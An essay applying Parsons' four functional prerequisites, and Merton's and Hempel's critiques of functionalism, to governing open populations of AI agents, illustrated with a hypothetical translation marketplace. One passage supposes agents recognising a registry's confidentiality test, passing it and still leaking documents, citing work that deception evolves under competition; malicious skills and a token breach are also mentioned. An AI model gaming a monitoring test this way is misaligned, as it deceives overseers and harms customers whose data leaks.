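# Parsons' functional prerequisites as a checklist for governing populations of AI agents

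## Parsons' four functions and what it means to apply them to AI agents

Talcott Parsons (1902–1979) was an American sociologist who spent much of his career studying how a society holds together when its members could always do otherwise. As part of his answer, he argued that any social system must perform four tasks to last, known as functional prerequisites. It must obtain resources from its surroundings and make them usable (adaptation), set collective goals and mobilise resources for them (goal attainment), coordinate its members and deal with the conflicts between them (integration), and maintain its values and pass them on to newcomers (latency, or pattern maintenance). Sociologists call the scheme AGIL, after the initials.

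Heckscher (2009), in *Parsons as an Organization Theorist*, calls Parsons the most influential American sociologist of the 1950s and 1960s but says people rarely read him now. Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, nevertheless turns Parsons' four functions into a checklist for governing large populations of AI agents, which are programs built on language models that pursue tasks on someone's behalf with little supervision. How well the checklist suits this purpose depends on what Parsons meant by a function and what kind of thing an agent population is.

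### Agent populations

An agent population consists of many AI agents that act on or communicate with one another, whether run by different people or by a single organisation. For some years the usual form was the pipeline, in which an engineer uses a tool such as CrewAI, AutoGen or LangGraph to set which agent does the research and which writes the code. The organisation that built the pipeline can stop it.

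OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents that became public in late 2025, produced a looser arrangement. Individuals and firms run OpenClaw agents on their own hardware or on rented servers. The agents acquire abilities from ClawHub, a registry where anyone may publish a "skill" without asking permission, and meet on Moltbook, a social network for agents laid out like Reddit. Ruan reports that, as of March 2026, OpenClaw had more than two million monthly users, ClawHub had received over 10,700 skills, and more than 770,000 agents had registered on Moltbook. But only about 90,700 of those agents, or 12 per cent, were active during the period one study of the network covered.

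No one controls the whole population of agents. Each agent answers to a principal, the person or organisation it acts for, and most principals do not know one another. Moltbook's operator can close an account, but the agent behind it keeps running on its principal's machine. Agents connect through shared technical standards, such as Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol for finding and messaging other agents and x402 for paying them small sums. Publishing a standard does not let Google stop the agents that use it.

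### How a list of prerequisites became four boxes

In January 1950, the social scientists Aberle, Cohen, Davis, Levy and Sutton published "The Functional Prerequisites of a Society" in the journal *Ethics*. Parsons took up the problem in *The Social System* (1951). He acknowledged a debt to their work but wrote that his treatment "departs from it rather radically". He wanted to deduce the prerequisites from the general nature of human action, starting at the most abstract level and adding detail step by step.

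The book does not yet contain the four functions. Parsons begins with three interdependent things, individual people, the system of their interactions, and a culture, each of which limits the other two. The demands on a society's members cannot be so great that they stop functioning as organisms and personalities. Parsons compares an unmet need to a spring, which takes more and more pressure to hold down and may finally break. A society also has to motivate enough people to play their roles. This can fail through disruption, where people interfere with what others are doing, or through withdrawal, where they stop doing their part. Finally, a society has to maintain a minimum of culture: a language, some technical knowledge, and some standards of value.

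Parsons judged an act by its consequences for the system, whatever its motive, so even a respectable private interest can be disruptive. This applies easily to AI agents, since an agent that floods a marketplace with duplicate offers disrupts it whether or not the agent has anything like a motive. His account of motivation is harder to apply because it relies on people being able to learn many different patterns of behaviour and caring how others react to them. These traits also support his argument that order rests on shared values.

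The number four has a separate origin in Robert Freed Bales's research at Harvard on how small groups talk. *A Set of Categories for the Analysis of Small Group Interaction* (Bales, 1950) proposed a way of coding what went on in these groups. In the typical case described by Parsons, Bales and Shils (1953), a few people hold a face-to-face discussion for perhaps one to three hours, and the researcher assigns every act to a category according to its bearing on the group and its current goal. In the same book, *Working Papers in the Theory of Action*, Parsons and colleagues connected these categories with his "pattern variables", a set of dilemmas he thought every actor faces, such as whether to judge a person by general standards or by a personal tie.

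This work produced the first version of the four functions, though accounts of the step differ a little. Heckscher writes that Bales had already arrived at four categories from his observations, while Lidz and Staubmann (2018), in *It's Not What You Think*, describe the four functions as a more efficient method than Bales' longer list. The observations covered a few people in a room for an afternoon, but the book immediately applied the result to the major institutions of a society. The justification for doing so was that the categories were abstract, since nobody had coded the acts of a whole nation.

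Parsons and Neil Smelser made the scheme stricter in *Economy and Society* (1956). According to Lidz and Staubmann, the book treated the four functions as a closed set, with the economy as society's adaptive subsystem. The polity handles goal attainment, the "societal community" coordinates particular ties and loyalties, and the "fiduciary system" maintains general values.

The set closes at four because it comes from two distinctions with two sides each. One separates a system's dealings with its surroundings from the upkeep of its internal order. The other separates means from ends, or more exactly the building up of resources for general use from the commitment of those resources to a particular purpose. (Heckscher labels the sides of this distinction latent and consummatory; other writers say instrumental and consummatory.)

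| | Means: resources for general use | Ends: resources committed to a purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **External: dealings with the surroundings** | Adaptation | Goal attainment |
| **Internal: the system's own order** | Latency | Integration |

Latency fits under "means" if one thinks of values as a stock to draw on. Heckscher's example is American law, where the Constitution holds general principles in reserve and the legal system moves back and forth between those principles and particular cases.

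Citizendium's *Talcott Parsons* quotes Parsons as writing that systems of action "could be exhaustively analyzed" through the four problems. He was right, but any two yes-or-no questions sort everything into four boxes. One could sort the tasks of governing a marketplace by whether they cost money and whether they need a lawyer, and leave nothing out. Crossing two distinctions in this way does not guarantee that every box holds something a system cannot do without.

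Sorting an agent population's activities into the four functions requires first deciding who belongs to the population, because the scheme separates external from internal matters. If only agents are members, the money their principals pay in comes from outside, and obtaining it counts as adaptation. If the principals are members too, the same payment is internal. In *The System of Modern Societies* (1971), Parsons describes the units of a social system as "in the first instance human individuals", and allows groups to count as actors for certain purposes. This definition does not mention software, but Parsons had by then also applied the four functions to the organic world, so the scheme already had non-human applications. Ruan treats human values as the cultural system above the agent society, an agent's goals and memory as its personality, and the underlying model, tools and hardware as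 its body. In this account, governing institutions give the principals incentives, and the principals configure their agents accordingly.

### Sixteen cells

Parsons thought the four functions applied at every level, so each subsystem is itself a system with four functions of its own. Heckscher explains that business firms perform goal attainment within the economy. Churches and schools perform it within the sphere of values. A single firm can be divided the same way. Splitting each of the four functions into four gives sixteen cells. The names in this table follow Ruan. In each code, the first letter stands for the subsystem and the second for the function performed inside it.

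| Subsystem | Adaptation | Goal attainment | Integration | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Economy (A)** | A-A: investment and capital | A-G: production | A-I: entrepreneurship | A-L: economic commitments |
| **Polity (G)** | G-A: administration and resources | G-G: executive implementation | G-I: legislation and parties | G-L: authority and legitimation |
| **Societal community (I)** | I-A: allocation and interests | I-G: citizenship and enforcement | I-I: courts and interpretation | I-L: normative base |
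| **Fiduciary system (L)** | L-A: education and culture | L-G: kinship and socialisation | L-I: moral community | L-L: ultimate culture |

Some of these need substantial adaptation to apply to agents. Agents have no kin, so Ruan fills the L-G cell with the shaping of an agent's behaviour before its release, as a counterpart to childhood. The procedure also has no built-in stopping point. Ruan divides once more, into 64 yes-or-no sub-functions, to audit the OpenClaw ecosystem, and another round would give 256.

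The checklist departs from Parsons by treating its sixteen cells as institutions, each of which Ruan specifies as something to build. Lidz and Staubmann stress that in Parsons' later formulations the functions are abstract dimensions of action. A stock exchange, for example, may serve a political function although it is not usually considered a political institution. The University of Regina's *Sociology 250* lecture notes describe teachers as serving adaptation, goal attainment and integration in the same job. On this reading, a cell is an aspect of an arrangement that one can examine, and a population could cover all sixteen with far fewer than sixteen organisations.

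### What passes between the subsystems

Because the four subsystems are specialised, they have to deal with one another, and Parsons described an exchange for each of the six pairs. Heckscher's example is the exchange between the polity and the sphere of values. Political leaders need bodies such as churches to approve their authority as rightful. In return, leaders owe what Parsons called "moral responsibility for collective interest", which means tying their acts to values that people generally hold. The approval is useful only if the church is independent, because a mere appendage of the state will not persuade anyone to obey.

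The standard of value is utility in the economy, effectiveness in the polity, solidarity in the societal community and integrity in the fiduciary system. Because these standards differ, each subsystem needs a token that can be understood in the others. Parsons modeled these tokens on money, with power as the equivalent for the polity, influence for the societal community and value-commitment for the fiduciary system. *The Concept of Influence* (1963) describes influence as a general means of persuasion that can convince people without giving them the particular information behind a claim. Power, in Parsons' unusual sense, is a way to communicate that the system needs people to act together, and they obey willingly because they regard the demand as legitimate. Like money, these tokens can suffer inflation and deflation. In a crisis, people may trust political authority to deliver more than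 it can, then withdraw their trust and demand concrete results when it fails them.

Ruan proposes a counterpart for each token. Payments through x402 stand in for money, and reputation scores for influence. Mandates written into smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that execute automatically, stand in for power. The counterpart for value-commitment is the "attestation", a cryptographically signed declaration that an agent adheres to certain norms, which an issuing body can later revoke. Money and influence translate well enough, but power does not, because a smart contract executes whether or not anyone regards it as legitimate. That puts it closer to what Heckscher, following Parsons, calls mere force, which a system falls back on when it has no power to circulate. An attestation, which Ruan lists among the additions to Parsons, proves that somebody signed the declaration,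 but not that the agent adheres to the norms.

The checklist also differs from its source. Ruan writes that the economy and the fiduciary system are not adjacent, so anything passing between them must go through the other two systems. Parsons and Smelser put one of the economy's main exchanges at its boundary with pattern maintenance, the function the fiduciary system serves. Labour enters the economy across that boundary, and consumer goods leave across it. This could matter for agents, because the nearest thing to labour in an agent marketplace is the supply of trained and configured agents, which bring whatever values their training instilled. A checklist without that direct route would overlook this. Some of the trouble originates with Parsons, though. The sociologist John Scott (2020), who was then working on a book about him, calls his work on the four media incomplete and inconsistent.

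### Values at the top

Parsons also ranked the functions in what commentators call the cybernetic hierarchy. He took from cybernetics, the study of control through information and feedback, the idea that a part rich in information can steer a part rich in energy. Ruan's example is a thermostat, whose temperature setting uses almost no energy but controls the furnace. In a society, the order runs from latency through integration and goal attainment to adaptation, so values steer norms, norms steer politics, and politics steers the economy.

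In *The System of Modern Societies*, Parsons describes a more reciprocal relationship than the label suggests. He matches each function with a component of social structure: values with pattern maintenance, norms with integration, collectivities (groups with a definite membership and some division of tasks) with goal attainment, and roles with adaptation. Collectivities and roles are stable only when specific values and norms govern them, but values and norms become established only insofar as particular collectivities and roles put them into practice. Energy flows upward while information flows down. The top level defines the rules, as in a game of chess, but does not determine the outcome.

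Mizobe (2017), in *Social System Theory and the Development of Sociological Theories*, objects even to this weaker version, arguing that the hierarchy gives values and norms too much weight and so makes it difficult to understand how real groups operate or where social change begins. Agent populations seem to fit the hierarchy poorly for the same reason, since people have built the registries, protocols and payment systems while much about common standards remains unsettled. Ruan presents the hierarchy as a design principle and does not claim that existing agent populations follow it, so this mismatch does not refute the proposal. But someone must still show that governance built from values downward works better among agents than governance built some other way, and Parsons cannot supply that because he wrote about people.

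### A marketplace, one function at a time

This example is invented, but its parts exist. A furniture importer in Leeds runs an agent that needs customs papers translated from Vietnamese. It searches an open registry, finds a translation agent that belongs to a student in Porto, and pays five cents a page through x402. Thousands of other agents make similar trades every day.

Adaptation covers what the market needs before it can sell anything: computing power, working skills, a means of payment, and money to keep the registry online. The four cells of the economy divide these needs further. Somebody has to fund the registry (A-A), and somebody has to produce skills and check that they work (A-G). ClawHub's users learned to take this second task seriously after the ClawHavoc attack, in which Ruan counts 1,184 malicious skills. Sellers may combine services in new ways, such as translation with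 form-filling (A-I). Agents from different makers must use a common message format, or trade stops (A-L).

The market needs goal attainment when it has to make a collective decision. Suppose sellers begin to offer forged certificates of origin. Someone must ban them, then find the money and staff to enforce the ban. In an open market, it is unclear who would do this. The registry's maintainers can remove a listing and a payment company can refuse a transaction, but neither has authority over the rest of the market.

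Now suppose the translation drops a digit from a tariff code, customs officers hold the shipment, and the importer's agent demands a refund that the student's agent refuses. Integration means settling such disputes with a rule about refunds, a person or program that applies it, and a record that later buyers can check. It also includes deciding who counts as a member, because a bad record does little to deter a seller that can return under a new name.

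Latency is harder to identify. Suppose the better sellers follow a standard that nobody keeps or resells a customer's documents. That standard has to survive even though new agents join every day and the student can swap the model underneath the translating agent overnight. Families and schools pass such standards on to people over years. Among agents, they might be maintained through the model's training, the principal's instructions, or a test that the registry requires before it lists a seller.

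The market also illustrates the exchanges and the hierarchy. Trading fees could pay for the refund service, which would make buyers more willing to spend. If the hierarchy held, the confidentiality standard would shape the rule on compensation for leaks, that rule would shape what the market's authorities decide to inspect, and the inspections would shape what a seller can profitably offer.

Some mechanisms serve more than one function. A reputation score helps buyers find a competent seller with little effort, which is adaptation. It also punishes bad conduct, which is integration, and if it rewards confidentiality, it helps maintain that standard, which is latency. Ruan classifies reputation under integration, as the counterpart of influence, but another reader of Parsons could defend a different choice.

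### Three claims

A person who recommends the checklist might be claiming any of three things, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

The sorting claim is that the four functions classify the tasks of governing an agent population. One could test it by checking whether different people assign the same arrangement to the same function, and whether the functions reveal tasks that other lists miss. In places Ruan claims little more than this, calling the mapping an interpretive heuristic and disclaiming any proof that it is complete. A good classification can be useful without implying that a population will fail if one of the functions is missing.

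The necessity claim is that a population lacking one of the functions will fail. Textbooks state this without qualification, as when McGraw Hill's *Integrative Efforts* says any system must perform the four functions "in order to survive". Parsons was more guarded in 1951, conceding that nobody knew accurately where the limits lay. He did define failure as disintegration, which happens when the boundary between a system and its surroundings disappears. By that definition, a marketplace full of fraud has not failed as long as it remains distinct and keeps trading, although a regulator would consider it a failure.

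Ruan argues that an agent society needs some institutions under all four functions to stay viable over time, but only recommends filling all sixteen cells. Ruan says the case would be weaker if, for example, a population kept up cooperation and human alignment with fewer than eight cells filled across at least three of the functions, or if a complete gap, such as having no latency institutions, proved stable in several independent ecosystems.

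The visibility claim is that an outsider can tell which function is lacking. Auditors and regulators most need this claim to hold, but the theory itself gives reason to doubt it. The University of Regina's notes explain that the fourth function, which is at the top of the hierarchy, is "latent" because it may be less apparent than the other three. In the marketplace, an auditor might find that the registry's terms of service don't mention customers' documents. The auditor couldn't tell from the terms whether the sellers have no standard for those documents or their developers trained one into the models.

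## Merton's objection: a missing institution is not a missing function

An auditor checking what an agent population lacks will usually look for institutions, because they are easier to find than functions. If a market has no court, the auditor records that nothing settles its disputes. The sociologist Robert K. Merton objected to the assumption that a missing institution means a missing function in a 1949 essay, some years before Parsons arrived at the four functions.

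### Three assumptions

Merton was a functionalist himself. He defined a function as an observed consequence that helps a system adapt or adjust, and he wanted sociologists to keep looking for such consequences. But he objected to three postulates that functionalists, mostly anthropologists, had adopted and did not need. *Robert K. Merton in His Own Words*, a selection of passages from the 1968 edition, includes his argument against each.

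Functional unity is the assumption that a standard practice serves the whole society. Merton replied that whether it does is a question of fact, since a practice may help some groups and harm others. He understood why anthropologists tolerated the assumption, since they mostly studied small, closely integrated societies without writing. Agent populations differ because their members act for strangers whose interests conflict. For example, a rule that refunds every unhappy buyer helps the people whose agents buy at the expense of those whose agents sell.

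Universal functionalism holds that every custom that persists does something useful for the society. Merton weakened this to a working assumption that whatever persists has, on balance, useful consequences either for the society as a whole or for a subgroup powerful enough to keep the arrangement going by coercion or persuasion.

Merton separated two claims within the notion of indispensability. One is that a society cannot do without certain functions, which is the idea of a functional prerequisite. The other is that it cannot do without the particular institutions that now perform them. He rejected the second claim by citing a "major theorem" of functional analysis, that the same function may be "diversely fulfilled by alternative items", which he called functional alternatives.

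Merton kept the idea of prerequisites but gave it a modest role. He wrote that needs are "permissive, rather than determinant, of specific social structures", so we cannot infer how a society settles disputes from the fact that it must. In the same essay, he complained that sociologists tend to define functional requirements circularly or discover them after the fact. The encyclopedia article *Functionalism in Sociology* similarly argues that the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski's "vital needs" were so general that he could not show why only particular cultural arrangements would meet them.

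Merton also classed Parsons' theory of social systems, along with Marx's historical materialism, as a general orientation. In his view, an orientation identifies the kinds of variable to consider without specifying how they are related. This would not undermine the sorting claim, but the necessity claim would need separate evidence.

### Functions that nobody intended

Merton (1957), in *Manifest and Latent Functions*, distinguished motives from consequences. He called a useful consequence manifest if the participants intend it and latent if they neither intend nor recognise it. (Parsons' latency function is a different concept.) His best-known example is the Hopi rain ceremony, which brings scattered members of the group together in a common activity even though it does not produce rain.

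Merton's industrial example is closer to an audit. Researchers at Western Electric's Hawthorne plant spent about two and a half years testing whether lighting affected workers' output. Output rose in the group whose lighting they changed, but also in the control group, whose lighting they left alone. They ran more experiments before they considered how the study itself was affecting the workers' relations with each other and with the people running the test room. Merton argued that they had been working merely as "engineers", checking whether a measure achieved its stated purpose.

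The political machine, the party organisation through which a boss ran many American cities, is an example of what an auditor could miss this way. The American constitution divides power so finely that, according to a writer Merton quotes, nobody had adequate authority to act when people demanded action. The boss gathered this scattered power and met needs that the official bodies did not, sometimes by breaking the law. An auditor with only the official documents would have reported that goal attainment was missing, because the documents did not show that the machine was performing it.

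The translation market has a similar gap, since nobody in it has the authority to ban sellers of forged certificates. Suppose one buyer publishes a list of sellers caught forging, and thousands of other buyers set their agents to refuse anyone on it. The list works as a ban, even though the buyer holds no office and the registry's rules do not mention it.

### Hempel's four steps

In "The Logic of Functional Analysis" (1959), the philosopher of science Carl Hempel asked what follows logically from saying that something has a function. His example was that the heartbeat has the function of circulating the blood. The heartbeat also produces heart sounds, but nobody calls those its function, so "function" must mean more than "effect". Hempel proposed that a function is an effect that secures something the organism needs to work properly, in this case the supply of nutrients and removal of waste.

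In general terms there is a system *s*, in conditions *c*, with a need *n* and an item *i* whose effects satisfy the need. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, sets out the argument that would have to work if the function of *i* is to explain why *i* exists:

1. *s* works adequately in conditions *c*.
2. *s* works adequately in *c* only if *n* is satisfied.
3. If *i* were present in *s*, then *n* would be satisfied.
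4. Therefore *i* is present in *s*.

The first two steps establish that *n* is satisfied. The third lets us infer from the item's presence that the need is met, but the conclusion requires the reverse inference. Salmon, in *The First Decade (1948-57)*, identifies the error as affirming the consequent and gives the example of the jackrabbit, which sheds heat through its large ears. Knowing only that an animal lives in a hot place and must keep cool, nobody could deduce that it has large ears, because animals can also cool themselves by sweating, as humans do, or panting, as dogs do.

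Changing the third step to "*n* would be satisfied only if *i* were present" would make the argument valid, but the new premise is usually false. Surgeons keep blood moving with artificial pumps, so a heart is not necessary for circulation. This left Hempel with a choice between an invalid argument and a false premise. As Cummins puts it, we can deduce from circulation only that there is a circulator of some kind.

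The philosopher Ernest Nagel defended the stronger premise by limiting it to particular circumstances. As far as anyone knows, green plants cannot photosynthesise without chlorophyll, and one might likewise say that a vertebrate that has had no surgery needs a heart. Cummins objects that the left kidney has the function of removing waste from the blood, yet in normal circumstances a person could lose it and the right one would do the work. Salmon adds that by 1961 Nagel doubted that the social sciences could dismiss alternatives so easily. Hempel concluded that functional analysis has at best heuristic value, meaning that it can suggest where to look.

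### The same inference, run backwards

An auditor with a checklist concludes that a need is unmet because an institution is missing, whereas Hempel was worried about people who infer that an institution exists because a need is met.

| | Explaining an institution | Auditing for an institution |
|---|---|---|
| **First premise** | If *i* is present, *n* is met | If *i* is present, *n* is met |
| **Second premise** | *n* is met | *i* is absent |
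| **Conclusion** | So *i* is present | So *n* is unmet |
| **Name of the error** | Affirming the consequent | Denying the antecedent |
| **Premise that would repair it** | *n* is met only if *i* is present | *n* is met only if *i* is present |

A heart-lung machine keeps a patient's blood circulating while the heart is stopped. Similarly, the auditor can infer a missing function from a missing institution only if nothing else could meet the need, and Merton rejected that claim about institutions.

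Some of Ruan's statements require this claim, such as that the framework specifies "what institutions a viable agent society must possess". Ruan also expects a society that lacks the functions to fail in predictable ways "corresponding to the missing cells". The cells are institutions, so Ruan switches from functions to institutions within the same sentence.

Better wording of the items would avoid some of this. If the checklist asked "Do disputes between buyers and sellers get settled?" instead of "Is there a court?", a "no" would identify an unmet function rather than a missing institution. But the auditor could no longer answer by looking for a court. Very general items also detect little. Some way of dealing with disputes is plausibly necessary for a market to last, but almost every market has one, even if it is only that angry buyers leave. Because a court with published rules is more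 specific, an auditor can easily find that it is missing, but can also easily imagine a substitute.

Merton asked analysts to record which alternatives a practice excludes. Elwell, in *Merton on Structural Functionalism*, illustrates this with American marriage for love, which excludes both parents' choice of a spouse and marriage as an economic alliance. Before marking a court as absent, an auditor could likewise list the other ways a dispute might end.

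A missing institution is still evidence of a missing function, even when alternatives could perform it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a refund court would certainly settle disputes, and that an auditor starts with even odds that the market has one. There are three other ways to settle disputes, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of working. Before the auditor looks, the chance that disputes go unsettled is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 17 per cent. Finding no court raises it to about 34 per cent. If all three alternatives depend on knowing who the seller is, they will tend to fail together, and the chance could be as high as 70 per cent. It reaches 100 per cent only if no alternative can work. An auditor who marks any item as a gap is implicitly making an estimate like this.

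Ruan also argues from failures. A breach at Moltbook exposed 1.5 million tokens that let programs act in an agent's name, and more than 135,000 OpenClaw installations across 82 countries were open to the public internet. Ruan calls these "symptoms of an institutional vacuum". This is a better place to start, because the tokens clearly were not protected. But several different institutions might have prevented the breach, and possibly none would have, since even banks with regulators and auditors lose customer data.

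### Values that come from the developer

Latency seems the function most likely to have an outside alternative. Most agents run on a model that a company has trained to behave in certain ways, and several companies publish the standards they aim for. If the training works, new sellers would arrive in the translation market with much in common even if it had no school, creed or induction for them.

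Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes the values and character it wants its model Claude to have. It uses this document to train Claude, which could plausibly perform half of the latency function, passing values on to new members, because a new agent built on Claude has been trained before its first trade. Training does less for the other half, maintaining those values. The student in Porto can replace Claude overnight with an open-weight model that someone has retrained to be less scrupulous. Anthropic can also revise its constitution, and a large part of the market would then change its standards without anyone in the market deciding to.

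OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's own rules first, then the instructions of the business that deploys the model, then the user's. By default, text from anyone else, such as a message from another agent, is treated as information and carries no authority. This is useful in a market, since a seller should not be able to give orders to a buyer's agent. But most of the ranking concerns an agent's principals, the people it works for. The market also needs its sellers to protect a stranger's documents when their own principals would profit from selling them, and a ranking of principals does not by itself set that standard.

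Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above finishing a task. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), the company had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. The draft had therefore not yet passed on values to any agent. An auditor checking for a "published statement of values" would still tick the box for all three companies.

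Ruan's test for separating these cases is whether agents' own configurations embody an institution's norms. Until they do, the institution remains "aspirational rather than operative". The Microsoft draft fails this test for now, and the other two pass to the extent that training has changed what the models do. But Ruan's scheme has trouble placing the developers. It treats the model as part of the agent's body, which supplies capability "but not normative orientation", and in the L-G cell the principal shapes the agent before release. A company that trains a model for millions of principals it has never met is neither a member of the population nor the principal who shapes a particular agent.

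A function performed from outside the population still counts, even though the population depends on someone who could stop. In the same way, a patient whose blood is pumped by a machine has circulation, even though someone else can switch the machine off. Ruan partly accepts outside help. Standards bodies such as ISO and regulators could vouch for agents at first, with the authority moving to the population's own institutions as these mature. Merton would ask why the authority has to move. Dependence on outsiders is a good reason to want a second arrangement, but it doesn't mean the function is missing.

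### Sanctions from hosts and courts

Outside institutions might also perform integration. If the student rents a server, the hosting company can shut the agent down within minutes, and the company that supplies the model can cancel the account. Either sanction is stronger than a bad review. But a host acts on breaches of its own terms, such as unpaid bills or malware, and would have little reason to care about a dropped digit in a tariff code. It also doesn't compensate the importer, and the student can move to another host or run the agent at home. Hosts can therefore perform part of integration by removing some harmful members, but they do almost nothing to settle disputes.

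Unlike the host, a court can hear both sides, apply a rule and order the student to pay compensation, and the student cannot escape that order by renaming the agent. But the court must first know who the student is, and a lawsuit between Leeds and Porto costs far more than a job at five cents a page. The importer might sue over a held shipment worth £40,000, but nobody would sue over a £30 mistake. Courts may therefore settle the few large disputes well and leave thousands of small ones unresolved, though the threat of a lawsuit may make sellers more careful.

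Neither alternative covers the whole function. The large cases have dispute settlement and the small ones don't, so either answer to a yes-or-no item would be wrong for some cases.

### When an institution does harm

Merton defined a dysfunction as an observed consequence that lessens a system's adaptation or adjustment, and he also allowed for consequences that make no difference. The same institution can help one group, harm another and have no effect on a third. A binary checklist gives a point for each institution present and never subtracts points for dysfunctions.

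The list of forgers protects buyers and does not harm honest sellers as long as it is accurate. But if a rival falsely reports the student, the buyer who keeps the list adds the name, and there is no way to appeal, the student loses the trade overnight. If false reports work, other sellers will learn to make them, and the arrangement that drove out forgery becomes a way for competitors to harm each other. Enforcement would be marked as present on the checklist both before and after this change. A large seller with a well-known name will survive false reports better than a student will, and may want the list to stay as it is. Merton had this kind of case in mind when he wrote that an arrangement can persist because it serves a powerful subgroup.

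Monitoring can fail less visibly. Suppose the registry tests every new seller for confidentiality by sending it a marked document and checking whether it leaks. Agents that can recognise the test will pass it and go on selling real documents. Ruan takes this danger seriously, citing a finding by Ying and colleagues (2026) that deception evolves as a dominant strategy under competitive pressure and carries over to new settings. Such a test can be worse than none because buyers may trust the certificate and share more. If wary buyers used to send 100 confidential documents a month and a tenth of them leaked, sending 1,000 at the same leak rate would raise the number of leaks from ten to 100.

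Ruan proposes strengthening each institution with cryptographic enforcement and mechanism design (writing rules so that self-interested parties do best by behaving as the designer wants). This may reduce cheating, but it does not help the seller wrongly named on the list, since flawless enforcement of a false report still harms the seller. To find that harm, an auditor would have to ask, as Merton did, what an arrangement does and to whom.

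### What a designer can answer

The most natural reply is that Hempel was writing about explanation and Ruan is writing about design. Ruan calls the framework a "design specification" and says it does not predict how agents will behave. Cummins' argument gives this reply some support. We can explain why a sundial has an upright piece by saying that its shadow tells the time, because somebody put it there for that reason. If a stone had fallen into position when a building collapsed, people might still tell the time by it, but its usefulness would not explain how it got there. Cummins concludes that a function can explain a thing's presence only if the thing is an artefact or part of one. A dispute court built on purpose is an artefact, and its designer does not need to deduce its existence from the market's needs, so Hempel's original difficulty does not arise.

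The designer's reply defends recommendations to build an institution, but not the backward inference from a missing institution to a missing function. Recommending a court because it would settle disputes is sound if courts do settle disputes. But the claims that a market must have a court, or that its disputes go unsettled because it has none, hold only if nothing else would settle them.

A designer can go further by arguing, as Merton did, that alternatives are limited. Because the parts of a society depend on one another, only some substitutes will fit, and Merton thought that forgetting this leads to utopian thinking. In an open market where sellers can change hosts, models and names at will, an internal court with a shared record might be the only arrangement that works for small claims. This claim is limited to one kind of market and could be tested by comparing markets with and without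 such a court. A designer might also recommend the court as a backup, like a second kidney, for a function that hosts and developers already perform to some extent. Merton's argument does not apply to that recommendation, because a backup is worth having even when it is not necessary.

Defenders of functional explanation have a different answer. In *Constructing Social Theories* (1968), the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued that a function can explain an institution if there is a feedback loop. When something disturbs a condition that people need, the institution becomes more active and restores it, much as a cold room switches on a furnace. In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), the philosopher G. A. Cohen held that some mechanism must exist, but that a regular pattern of institutions appearing where they would be useful could justify the explanation before anyone had identified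 the mechanism. Salmon likewise regards Larry Wright's 1976 causal account of functions as the breakthrough on functional explanation.

These accounts can explain why a particular court exists and persists, but they do not show that disputes go unsettled in a market without one. A working feedback loop would make unsettled disputes less likely, because pressure from an unmet need may lead to a blocklist or a stricter host instead. The accounts do suggest that an auditor can better detect a missing function by watching what happens after a disturbance. When forged certificates start to circulate in the translation market, the registry may remove listings, the keeper of the blocklist may add names, or buyers may begin to demand originals. If nobody responds and the forgeries keep selling, the auditor has found an unmet need without having to guess which institution should have met it.

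## Shared values as the basis of order, and Dahrendorf's case against it

Any seller in the translation market could forge a certificate of origin, and the temptation is considerable because honest work pays five cents a page. If forgery stays rare anyway, Parsons would explain the restraint by saying that members of a lasting social system share standards and have mostly come to want what those standards require. Critics began attacking this claim in the 1950s, and it is also the hardest part of his theory to apply to AI agents.

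### The Hobbesian problem

Parsons took the problem of order from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher who asked how people would live without a government. Hobbes reasoned that people want what others have, and force and fraud are often the quickest ways to get it, so everyone has a reason to strike first. He concluded that people would agree to obey a sovereign strong enough to punish anyone who broke the peace. In *The Structure of Social Action* (1937), Parsons objected that this solution requires more foresight than Hobbes otherwise assumes people have. People who chase immediate advantage would have to see the situation as a whole and give up force and fraud for good.

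The same book distinguishes factual order, which exists wherever an observer can predict what will happen, from normative order, which exists where people follow rules they treat as binding. A market in which every seller cheats has factual order, because buyers can predict the cheating. Parsons wanted to explain normative order.

*The Social System* (1951) restates the problem for two parties. Suppose the importer's agent decides whether to pay in advance based on whether it expects a careful translation, and the student's agent decides how much effort to spend based on whether it expects the buyer to pay and come back. Parsons calls this situation, in which each party's choice depends on what it expects of the other, double contingency.

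1. Each party's result depends on what the other does, and both could act in several ways.
2. Their expectations can match only if both judge conduct by common standards.
3. When the standards are shared and clear, each party tends to reward conduct that meets them and punish conduct that doesn't, so conforming usually pays.
4. People who grow up among such reactions internalise the standards. They then want to conform even when it brings no particular advantage.
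5. Internalised standards last, so each party can rely on the other and the relationship becomes stable.

Parsons called a standard institutionalised when conforming to it both satisfies people's own wants and earns good reactions from others who matter to them. He contrasted internalisation with "expediency", the attitude of a seller who keeps documents private only because it would lose customers if they leaked. Expediency can hold a relationship together for a while, but Parsons thought that a system based on it alone would return to Hobbes' problem of order. He concluded that all but the most fleeting interactions need some fit between shared values and what the participants want, and called this "the fundamental dynamic theorem of sociology".

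Parsons qualified the theorem more than his critics sometimes acknowledged. He compared a perfectly integrated society to a frictionless machine, a useful theoretical idea that is unknown in practice, and he described the complete breakdown of normative order as an equally unreal limit. He also warned against inferring people's motives from their roles. For example, two sellers may both protect documents, one out of conscience and the other because it is too bored by the work to read them.

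### Strong and weak consensus

On the strong reading of "common standards", members share ultimate values, such as a view of what a good society is for. On the weak reading, they accept common procedures, such as voting, contracts or courts, while disagreeing about what to achieve through them.

Parsons often wrote as though order required the strong version. He accepted that some people belong to a group mainly because it is useful to them, but argued that this attitude cannot be what makes it a group, and that solidarity suffers where the attitude predominates. Double contingency supports only a weaker claim. The importer and the student must agree on what counts as a finished translation and when payment is due, but they can hold opposite views about free trade, or about whether machines should translate customs papers at all.

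His later work moved some way towards the weak version. In *The System of Modern Societies* (1971), Parsons described "value generalisation", in which a society restates its values more abstractly as its activities become more varied. A farming village can agree in detail on what a good farmer does. A society that also contains surgeons, bankers and film directors needs a more general value, such as doing useful work competently, which each occupation then spells out for itself. Some groups resist because the general version seems to them to abandon their real commitments, and Parsons called this resistance fundamentalism.

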